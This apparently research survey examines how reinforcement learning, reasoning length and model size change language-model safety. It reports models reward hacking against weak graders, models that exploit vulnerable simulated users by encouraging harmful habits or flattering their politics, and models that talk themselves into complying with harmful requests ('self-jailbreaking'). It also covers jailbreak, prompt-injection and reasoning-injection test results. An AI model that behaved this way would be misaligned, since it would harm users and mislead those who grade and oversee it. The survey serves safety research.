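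Some of the improvement from the empty block comes from the scoring. *SafeChain* judged each response as a whole, and an empty block contains nothing for the judge to flag. The paper's separate scores for reasoning and answers allow an estimate of how much this matters. With normal reasoning, 41.1% of responses to the harmful requests were safe in both parts, and another 22.4% had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, so about 63.5% of the answers were safe. With the empty block, the six models averaged about 99%. Of the 58-point gain, roughly 22 points reflect what the judge read and 36 reflect safer answers. (The separate scores also include the full-size R1, which was not in the editing experiment, so the split is approximate.)

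A 36-point gain in safe answers suggests that R1's distilled models can still refuse but their usual reasoning prevents it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning masks safety behavior that remains in the model. Its method, SafeReAct, trains a model to recover its hidden safety representations, and brought the rate of harmful responses close to 0% on two benchmarks. However, *SafeChain* tested only harmful requests, so the near-perfect scores with an empty reasoning block might partly reflect a model that refuses too readily when its response begins in an unfamiliar way.

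### Sibling releases

Zhou and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B. DeepSeek-AI made R1-70B by fine-tuning that Llama model on long reasoning. The table shows the share of safe responses or, for the two kinds of attack, the share of attacks that failed.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break company or government policy | 38.8% | 51.6% | 52.9% | 46.0% |
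| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 14.6% | 7.4% | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Requests to run malicious code | 82.2% | 49.6% | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 15.4% | 26.1% | 17.9% | 25.4% |
| Prompt injection | 65.7% | 59.8% | 74.9% | 61.0% |

R1 was safer than V3 on policy requests and jailbreaks, and less safe on the other three tests. The 6-point difference on prompt injection comes from only 251 cases and could be chance, but the 33-point drop on malicious code could not. R1's second round of RL, aimed partly at harmlessness, might account for the gains on ordinary policy requests. If so, that training didn't carry over to the more technical tasks. As with the hallucination results for these two models, the comparison can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of reasoning length or the rest of the later training.

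The Llama pair is easier to interpret because DeepSeek-AI made R1-70B by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text, with no further RL. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this made the model less safe in all their tests, but in their own results R1-70B resisted jailbreaks more often than Llama did. R1-70B did worse on the other tests, which shows that a model can become less safe when it learns to reason, even without more RL. *SafeChain* also compared the two models' responses to harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged Llama's response safer in 45.7% of 350 pairs and R1-70B's safer in 32.3%.

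The two models in a pair can also differ in how harmful their unsafe responses are, which a count of those responses doesn't measure. Among policy requests that both models answered unsafely, the reasoning model's answers were generally more detailed and more useful to someone with bad intentions. In simulated phishing conversations, V3 and R1 both attempted the deception in every trial, but R1 averaged 2.89 out of 5 for social-engineering skill, while V3 averaged 2.17. A model could therefore refuse slightly more often and still do more harm when it complies.

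Olmo 3 allows a cleaner comparison of sibling models because its developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training. Latif and colleagues compared its 7-billion-parameter Instruct and Think versions, which share a base model. The finished Think version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests and 15.3% of AILuminate requests, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for Instruct. The gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning (8.9% against 3.0%, and 13.8% against 4.8%), before either version underwent RL. As with R1-70B, the reasoning examples or the safety data that accompanied them more likely caused the gap than RL did. Latif and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in training data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

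### Why a switch can't measure the effect of RL

In the earlier notation, where a safety score is a function of size, RL compute and reasoning length, a switch measures

$$f(N, R, L_{\text{on}}) - f(N, R, L_{\text{off}})$$

$R$ is again RL compute. It is the same in both terms because both modes use the same weights, which RL has already changed. The table gives the share of attacks that Model E, an invented example that shows what this can hide, withstands.

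| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90% | 90% |
| After RL | 75% | 80% |

A researcher who has only the released model sees only the bottom row and reports that reasoning makes the model 5 points safer. That is true, and it is all a user choosing a mode needs to know. But it doesn't show that RL made the model 15 points less safe with reasoning off and 10 points less safe with it on. It also doesn't show that RL produced the benefit of reasoning in this example, since reasoning made no difference before RL. The researcher would find the same 5-point difference if RL had instead raised the scores from 60% to 75% with reasoning off and 80% with it on.

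Yang finds that reasoning makes Qwen3-8B easier to jailbreak, but this comparison doesn't show how RL affected the model's safety. RL may have made the model safer or less safe in both modes, or changed only one of them. Using an empty reasoning block doesn't remove this limitation, because the model keeps its trained weights.

As with Model B, filling in the whole table requires a copy saved before the extra RL. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off, but it doesn't come with that earlier copy. Olmo 3 does, but its two modes are separate models. An experimenter could get a no-reasoning mode from Olmo 3 Think by giving it an empty reasoning block, both before and after its RL stage, though the block might disturb one copy more than the other.

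## How more reinforcement learning changes safety at a fixed model size

Besides saved copies of Model E, a researcher needs a way to say how much RL each copy has had.

### Counting reinforcement learning

The total for a training run is roughly

$$\text{RL compute} = \text{updates} \times \text{attempts per update} \times \text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{cost per token}$$

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives typical values. By default, each update uses 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in total. Each attempt can have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution, so one update involves at most about 11 million tokens. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six. For the paper's 8-billion-parameter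 model, this is 64 billion operations per token, so 1,000 updates would take at most 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is almost a thousand times larger.

Even at a fixed model size, the number of updates can be a misleading measure of RL compute, because attempts often get longer during training. If the average attempt grew steadily from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, a copy of the model saved halfway through the updates would have used only 31% of the tokens, and so much less than half of the RL compute.

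Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, which include time when chips sit idle. When they kept the chips that generate attempts running continuously, training reached about the same final score with much less compute, so two runs with equal GPU-hours can contain different amounts of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts arithmetic operations instead, to isolate the compute the algorithm needs. Published estimates also differ. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, whereas Epoch AI's figure for R1 is about 20%.

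### Saved copies of one run

More RL brings diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues describe the share of held-out problems that a model solves after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the share of problems the model solves before RL, $A$ is the ceiling on that share, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose $R_0$ is 20%, $A$ is 60%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10 units. The model solves 24% of problems after 1 unit, 40% after 10, 56% after 100 and just under 60% after 1,000. The first two tenfold increases in RL each add 16 points, and the third adds 3.

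Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer in higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Many runs stop long before any ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau is usually far beyond the reach of teams with limited compute, and describes a simpler curve in which each doubling of compute gives the same gain.

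Both formulas predict success on tasks like those in training. The reward in these runs has no term for safety, so refusals may not follow the same curve. If a model's refusals stopped changing when its mathematics score levelled off, learning the task would be the likely cause of the change. If they kept changing after that, the continued updates would seem to be the cause.

The cleanest way to draw such a safety curve is to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a single run. They share a parameter count, pretraining, earlier safety training and usually a reward, so a real difference between two of them must come from the updates in between. Khatri and colleagues already test their models on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 updates, and a developer could also test each of those copies on a set of harmful requests.

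Comparing checkpoints still leaves some difficulties. Later checkpoints usually reason for longer, so the experimenter has to hold reasoning length constant. Some developers also change the reward partway through training, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1. And one run is a single sample, so a second run from the same starting point could change in different ways.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

The published Olmo 3 checkpoints come from the ends of training stages. They are further apart than checkpoints within one RL run, but they show how much each stage changes safety behavior. Latif and colleagues tested 12 of them, all with 7 billion parameters. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests and 35.4% of AILuminate requests. Supervised fine-tuning, which here includes safety data, cut these rates by 22 to 36 percentage points, depending on the version and the test.

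The later stages changed the unsafe rate much less. Preference tuning raised it in both the Instruct and Think versions, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. From the end of supervised fine-tuning to the finished model, the rate on SORRY-Bench fell by 1.3 points for Think and rose by 0.9 for Instruct. On AILuminate, it rose by 1.5 points for Think and 5.0 for Instruct. These changes combine the effects of preference tuning and RL, so they can't be used to measure the effect of RL alone.

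Latif and colleagues also tested Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, each of which went through RL directly from the base model on a different kind of task.

| Olmo 3 7B model | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Base model, no RL | 39.0% |
| RL on general tasks | 55.7% |
| RL on mathematics | 35.1% |
| RL on code | 25.7% |
| RL on a mixture | 20.2% |
| RL on following instructions | 10.3% |

All six models have the same size and pretraining, yet the highest unsafe rate is more than five times the lowest. The RL runs may have differed in length as well as in tasks. But the amount of RL is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because one run raised the unsafe rate by 17 points from the base model's and another lowered it by 29. To produce both changes, more training of a single kind would have to make a model first safer and then less safe, or the reverse.

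These rates are hard to interpret. A base model has had no training in refusing, and some of its answers may count as safe only because they are useless. RL on general tasks may have taught the model to answer the questions it was asked, which would raise the unsafe rate without changing its inclination to refuse.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Most RL for reasoning uses harmless math and code problems, but Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models can still lose their tendency to refuse harmful requests after such training. They tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the original models they were trained from, on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each reasoning model had 500 thinking tokens, and a language model rated only the final answers. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the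 requests, while their reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%.

The title refers to reasoning in which a model, without any trick from the user, supposes that a harmful request has an innocent purpose. Asked about stealing customers' card details, for example, a model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find such reasoning, after checking it against 250 reasoning texts that they had labelled by hand (93.9% precision, 93.0% recall). Depending on the model, this kind of reasoning preceded 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

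The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly written that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. The excuses were not copied from the training text. Phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" did not appear in the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1, one of the models.

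Further tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 help separate the effect of the changed weights from that of the written reasoning. Yong and Bach found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to complying with a request. At the last token of a harmful request, before the model had written any reasoning, s1.1-7B's activations pointed strongly towards compliance, while those of the Qwen model it came from pointed away from it. So part of the change was in the weights and did not depend on reasoning length.

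In 102 hand-labelled cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model gives itself an excuse to help, raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered a similar measure of perceived harm by 2.9. When the researchers made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, both measures barely changed (−0.2 and 0.1). When they pushed the activations back towards perceived harm after the excuse, the model refused more often. Since everything before the rewritten sentence was identical, this is good evidence that the excuse itself moves the model towards helping.

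A small amount of safety data prevented the damage. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained it. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, but the model refused anyway.

### Learning from reasoning text and learning from checked answers

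s1.1 learned by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, without RL. Other studies confirm that this kind of training can weaken refusals, though not in every model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of DeepSeek's reasoning. On 300 harmful requests, the share that the model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% at 3 billion parameters and from 13.3% to 25.3% at 7 billion. Both increases are more than three standard errors.

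The study's criterion requires safety to get worse while reasoning ability stays the same or improves. Two runs at 14 billion parameters did not meet it, and neither did Google's Gemma 3 4B or a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral. A model can fail the criterion by getting worse at reasoning, as the Mistral model did, but that model also showed no increase in harmful answers. The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the training text.

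Zhu and colleagues also found the pattern that Yong and Bach describe, in which a model recognizes harm and helps anyway. After training, a simple classifier using the model's activations could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. A second classifier for predicting whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Penalizing movement away from the refusal direction during training restored safety at both sizes and preserved scores on reasoning tests.

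RL on tasks with checkable answers seems to harm safety less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RL on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful prompts and two automatic judges. The rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 points after RL, but rose by 24.8 points in two models trained on reasoning text instead.

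That average for RL leaves out an important difference between starting models. The table shows the rate of harmful responses on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection.

| Starting model | Before | After RL | After fine-tuning on reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% (two algorithms) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | not tested |
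| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (mathematics), 14.9% (code) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% (OpenThinker), 50.3% (s1.1-32B) |

The improvement comes entirely from the mathematics model, which answered most harmful prompts before RL. In the other four RL runs, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.8 points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started out safest, had a rise of 5.8 points, about four standard errors, and the second judge also rated it more harmful on these prompts. The model showed no such rise on the four smaller sets. So the claim that RL leaves safety unchanged is a little too strong for models that already refuse well, but RL still reduced safety less than fine-tuning on reasoning text, which made the same model lose 3 to 7 times as much.

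Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why RL should be mild. They imagine that a model chooses among possible paths $r$ for its response, each with a chance of success $g(r)$ and a chance of being safe $s(r)$. Their version of RL includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible result of this training multiplies the probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales, which changes safety by

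$$\Delta S = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

More reinforcement learning changes safety only if the paths that earn reward are unusually safe or unusually unsafe. If success and safety are unrelated, the effects of reinforcing safe and unsafe paths cancel out, and safety stays the same.

The theory's weak point is that it treats each prompt separately. A harmful request has no correct answer for the reward to check, so the formula predicts no change in the response. In a real network, the same weights handle every prompt, so an update on algebra can change the response to a request about weapons. The penalty offers little protection either. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model, so a path certain to succeed gains a factor of $e^{1000}$ over one certain to fail. Large-scale recipes often drop the penalty, and the algorithm that Khatri and colleagues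 started from has none.

Yong and Bach's results conflict with these milder results, because they also found self-jailbreaking in models that they list as trained with RL alone. One of these is an Nvidia model from a project on prolonged RL. Khatri and colleagues describe their 7,400-update run as 3.5 times larger than that project's, which implies that the Nvidia run had about 2,100 updates. Cho and colleagues used early stopping, so a longer run might do more damage. But if the RL-only models started from models already trained on reasoning text, they may have lost their refusals before the RL began. The tests also differ. Testing the Nvidia model's starting point and copies saved during its RL on the same harmful requests would show which explanation is right.

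### Rewarding safety directly

The studies discussed so far reward correct answers. A developer can also reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and can check for refusals automatically. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), each prompt is labeled harmful or harmless, and a program detects whether the final answer is a refusal. The reward depends on whether the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. Including harmless prompts in training therefore discourages the model from refusing everything.

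*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared RL of this general kind with supervised fine-tuning. The reward came from a separate model that scored the reasoning and the answer together, rather than from a label. The RL used the same prompts as STAR-1, a set of 1,000 carefully selected examples of reasoning about safety, so differences in prompts don't affect its comparison with fine-tuning on STAR-1. The study also fine-tuned models on the safety examples released with *SafeChain*. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column gives accuracy on a mathematics competition.

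| Model and training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, no further training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| R1-7B, fine-tuned on *SafeChain* data | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% |
| R1-7B, fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| R1-7B, RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on *SafeChain* data | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% |
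| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

RL gave the best safety scores in both models and did not lower their mathematics scores, which Jia and colleagues present as an advantage over supervised fine-tuning. However, the choice of data mattered much more than the choice between RL and fine-tuning. For R1-7B, switching from *SafeChain* data to STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, and switching from fine-tuning to RL on the same prompts raised it by another 0.02. On AIR-Bench, the same changes raised the score by 0.34 and 0.07. Data also mattered more for Qwen3-8B, but by a smaller margin.

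AIR-Bench counts refusals and the study reports no test on harmless requests, so the results also don't show whether the models are overcautious. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use targeted attacks and that their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

A safety reward can repair safety lost in earlier training with fairly few updates. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) started from L1, the models that Aggarwal and Welleck trained to reason for a requested length. L1 had trained only on mathematics and science, and its 1.5-billion-parameter version was less safe than other models of its size. After 300 more iterations of the same RL method on *SafeChain* data, both the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter models were safer. Fine-tuning on that data did not make R1-7B safer, so the choice of training method may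 sometimes matter more than Jia and colleagues' main comparison suggests, although the two studies used different models and tests.

Safety also depends on which parts of the output the reward covers. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models separate safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in their intermediate reasoning. Rewarding only the safety of the answer could therefore leave the reasoning unsafe. The paper's method rewards safety in both the reasoning and the answer.

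### Amount, tasks and rewards

The same RL algorithm can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the reward. *Bait* (2026), which studies attackers who train a model with a harmful reward, reports that harmful RL is more destructive than supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, and that several concurrent studies found the same. One reason is that RL can break a model's safety training while preserving its abilities. Jia and colleagues' models became safer under RL, while some RL-Zero models ended up safer than their base model and others less safe. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), whether earlier safety training helps or hurts depends on how the RL environment is designed.

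Cho and colleagues' formula suggests how the amount of RL fits in. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the model close to its starting point, the change in safety is approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(s, g)$$

Here $1/\beta$ behaves like an amount of RL, because a weaker penalty lets training move the model further. On this idealized account, more RL makes a model safer if safety and reward have a positive covariance, meaning that safer behavior tends to earn higher reward, and less safe if the covariance is negative. The amount of RL alone does not determine whether safety improves or declines.

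The evidence so far suggests that the choice of RL task and reward affects refusals more than the amount of RL does. At a fixed size, changing the RL task moved Olmo 3's unsafe rate by up to 45 points, and replacing a correctness reward with a safety reward turned small losses into large gains. The amount of RL has been tested much less thoroughly. None of these studies measured refusals at regular intervals along one long run, and most of the open models had far less RL than commercial ones. Khatri and colleagues note that xAI increased RL compute from Grok-3 to Grok-4 by a factor similar to OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct drifted by 5.8 points after a short run on mathematics. Over a run many times longer, such a drift could stay small or keep growing, and only measurements at a series of checkpoints can show which.

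## One reinforcement-learning recipe applied to models of several sizes

Comparing checkpoints from one training run shows how RL changes a model of fixed size. To measure the effect of size, researchers can apply the same RL recipe to models of several sizes and compare the results. But the same recipe rarely gives every size the same amount of training, and how researchers adjust for this can determine whether larger models look safer or less safe.

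### Size alone

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which first appeared in 2024, before the first reasoning models, tested for an effect of size without any RL. It fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them with character strings found by optimization. It counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes weren't counted as successful attacks.

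Larger models were often harder to attack, but not always. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference. The 2025 version of the study also covers Qwen2.5 models, for which size helped on some tasks but not others.

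Size had a steady effect in only one test, in which Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests under attack. Each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one. These were the only models in the comparison with safety training, and the researchers suggest that larger models learn more from it.

In reasoning models, an attacker's text can also end up inside the reasoning, for example when a model searches the web before it answers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using DeepSeek's distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They placed harmful requests either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reasoning about a harmless question. Larger models were better at resisting requests in the message, but the smallest model was best at resisting those in the reasoning.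 The smallest models in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, also best resisted attacks in the reasoning.

The same weakness appeared without an attacker. Yang and colleagues started the models off with a short passage of reasoning about an unrelated problem, then let them continue. The 7B model's accuracy was 1.3 times the 70B model's, even though larger models were better at recognizing irrelevant reasoning when asked to judge it. In 28 of 30 failures that the researchers read, the 70B model continued in the style of the unrelated reasoning. A larger model may be more inclined to continue a text consistently, which is a disadvantage when someone else wrote the beginning.

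DeepSeek-AI built the 8B and 70B models from Llama and the others from Qwen, so models in the R1 family differ in starting model as well as size. The s1.1 models all come from Qwen, so their matching trend is more convincing.

### The same RL for eleven chat models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* comes closest to a controlled test of size under RL. The researchers trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families, for 300 updates each, using the same algorithm DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero. At each update, a model wrote five answers to each of two prompts. Answers were limited to 256 tokens and there was no separate reasoning phase, so reasoning length played almost no part.

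The reward came from a Llama model that played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when told what they wanted to hear. The researchers trained every model separately in three environments.

| Environment | Situation | What gameable users reward | How the model can recognize them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | A therapy chatbot talks to a patient with a problem such as drinking | Encouraging the habit | The prompt includes notes on the patient's character |
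| Action Advice | A general chatbot advises someone who is thinking of starting to smoke, for example | Encouraging the person to start | The person's message seeks approval |
| Political QA | A general chatbot answers questions about politics | Agreeing with the user's politics | The user's message sounds entrenched |

A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation (HEX). In the first two environments, this meant how strongly the answer encouraged the harmful behavior, and in the third, how closely it followed the user's politics. At training step $t$ the measure is

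$$\text{gap}(t) = \text{HEX}_{\text{gameable}}(t) - \text{HEX}_{\text{other}}(t)$$

and a model's result is the largest gap in its run. A model that averages 6 with gameable users and 2 with everyone else has a gap of 4. A model that averages 6 with everyone has a gap of 0, so the measure detects selective exploitation and misses a model that gives everybody harmful advice.

The scores seem sound. The three researchers rated 150 answers by hand, and GPT-4.1 mini's ratings matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's. The simulated users are less convincing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same answers from the user's point of view, its ratings were within one point of the Llama model's only 12% of the time. The models may therefore have learned, in part, to satisfy the preferences of one particular Llama model.

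### Safer in one environment and less safe in two

The table gives rank correlations across the 11 models. A value of −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every increase in model size, and +1 that it grew with every increase.

| Environment | Size and largest gap | Size and highest reward reached |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | +0.36 (not significant) |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.69 |
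| Political QA | +0.72 | +0.72 |

With the same algorithm and the same number of steps, larger models exploited vulnerable patients less and exploited the other two kinds of user more. The Political QA result is the least certain. The paper reports a correlation of 0.72 for all 11 models, but correlations between 0.12 and 0.56 when one model is left out at a time. Those values should scatter around 0.72, so something in the analysis is probably wrong, and the true correlation could be weak.

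Therapy Talk and Action Advice are similar enough for the researchers to look for the cause by turning one into the other. They changed Action Advice in three stages and measured the correlation with size after each:

1. They told the model that it was a therapy chatbot. This alone removed the clear positive correlation.
2. They added notes describing the user as vulnerable. The correlation moved slightly towards the Therapy Talk result, but varied a lot between runs.
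3. They drew the messages of both kinds of user from the same pool, so that tone no longer gave gameable users away. The correlation then came close to the Therapy Talk result.

Larger models seem better at noticing both kinds of cue. They become more careful when the prompt says that the user is a vulnerable patient, but they are also better at learning which users will reward flattery when the only cue is a tone that invites it.

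The rewards differed too. Among answers to gameable users, the HEX score alone accounted for 65% of the variation in reward in Political QA, 29% in Action Advice and 5% in Therapy Talk. Asking the patient a question also raised the reward in Therapy Talk, so a model could please its users without encouraging them to drink. This fits the formula by Cho and colleagues, in which RL changes safety to the extent that safety and reward vary together. But the 5% might also be low because the models gave few harmful answers in Therapy Talk for the judge to reward.

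### Two base models with the same RL

The negative correlation in Therapy Talk could mean that size protects a model, or that larger models have kept more of their safety training. To find out which, the researchers applied the same RL to two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which had no chat or safety training. Both developed large gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while the 7B chat models showed little or no exploitation. The researchers conclude that safety training, not size, protects the models.

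The comparison shows that 7 billion parameters are not enough to protect a model. It is weaker evidence on whether size matters once a model has had safety training. The smallest chat models exploited users about as much as the base models did, despite their chat training. So protection seems to require both safety training and a model large enough to retain it, unless developers trained their small models less thoroughly. Testing base models of 2 and 14 billion parameters would help settle this, but the researchers tested base models only at 7 billion parameters, and only in Therapy Talk. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, including an instruction to act as a therapist, so refusal training may not account for all of the protection.

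The proposed mechanism is that this kind of RL can reinforce only what a model already writes. Each run produced 3,000 answers, about 1,500 of them to gameable users. If a poorly protected model starts out encouraging a harmful habit in 1% of its answers to these users, and a well-protected one in 0.01%, then at those rates the first would write about 15 such answers during the run and the second an average of 0.15. Most runs of the second model would therefore contain no harmful answers to reinforce.

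On this account, safety training might only delay the harm, and a run 100 times longer would give the second model 15 harmful answers too. The study's 4-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved as if this had happened. Its exploitation did not increase during the first half of the run, then rose sharply, and it ended with a larger gap than the two smaller Qwen models. A researcher who had stopped after 150 updates would have reported that it was safe. The 7B and 14B models might show the same rise later, or they might never show it.

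Tests before RL would not have identified the 4B model as the risky one, because it started with a gap of zero, as did the 7B and 14B models. Across all 11 models, the gap before RL was not significantly correlated with size in any environment. Most existing safety benchmarks were also poor predictors. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted exploitation well in Action Advice (a correlation of −0.87, with less sycophantic models exploiting users less) but not in Therapy Talk.

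### Reward hacking at several sizes

Other studies find that size has different effects on how models exploit a flawed reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, rewarded each answer by checking it against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then rechecked the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited. The panel rejected about 39% of them at the first checkpoint, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training at all three sizes. Larger models gave better answers, as scored by the panel, but gained undeserved credit at the same rate.

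In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that read images, reward hacking was less common in larger models, particularly with a better-designed reward. Even with the best combination of reward and data, 11.9% remained at 32 billion parameters.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that the starting model matters a lot even when size barely changes. Three Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through identical training, but their rates of reward hacking on a separate set of coding problems differed widely. Qwen3-8B went from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after RL. A difference between a 7B and a 14B model from different families could therefore be due entirely to family rather than size.

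### Why one recipe is not one dose

A recipe fixes the number of updates, the learning rate, the reward and the training problems. The amount of RL a model receives is harder to define, because the same recipe can use much more compute on one model than on another, and models can learn very different amounts from it.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied one simple reinforcement-learning recipe to 10 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each update used 1,024 mathematics problems with 8 attempts at each, and the only reward was 1 point for a correct answer. The experiment measured ability, not safety, but it shows how unevenly the same recipe can work across models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

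| Model | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2% | 56.8% | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | 13.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | 22.0 |

The gains have no consistent relationship with model size. Response lengths also changed at different rates. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 updates, while those of Qwen2.5-7B and 32B lengthened slowly. In a safety test, these models would therefore differ in how much they had learned and how long their responses were, as well as in size.

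The recipe also varied slightly between models. Zeng and colleagues found that training fails if the problems are too hard. For example, Mistral-7B got worse as its training problems got harder, because it rarely earned a reward. They therefore gave easy problems to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, medium ones to the smallest Qwen model and hard ones to the rest. They also used a simpler prompt for four of the weaker models, and made the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times stronger for models with more than 14 billion parameters. These choices make sense for RL, but each could also affect how much of its safety training a model keeps.

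Even a setting that stays the same can have a different effect at each size. The study of 11 chat models saved memory by training a small add-on to each layer instead of all the weights. If a layer is a $d \times d$ grid of weights and the add-on has rank $r$, the add-on contains $2dr$ numbers, which is a share

$$\frac{2dr}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d}$$

of the layer. The study used a rank of 8 for every model. That share is 1.6% for a layer 1,024 wide and 0.3% for one 5,120 wide. Larger models usually have wider layers, so the add-on is smaller in proportion. This could limit how far RL moves a larger model from its safety training, although the share alone doesn't determine the size of the change.

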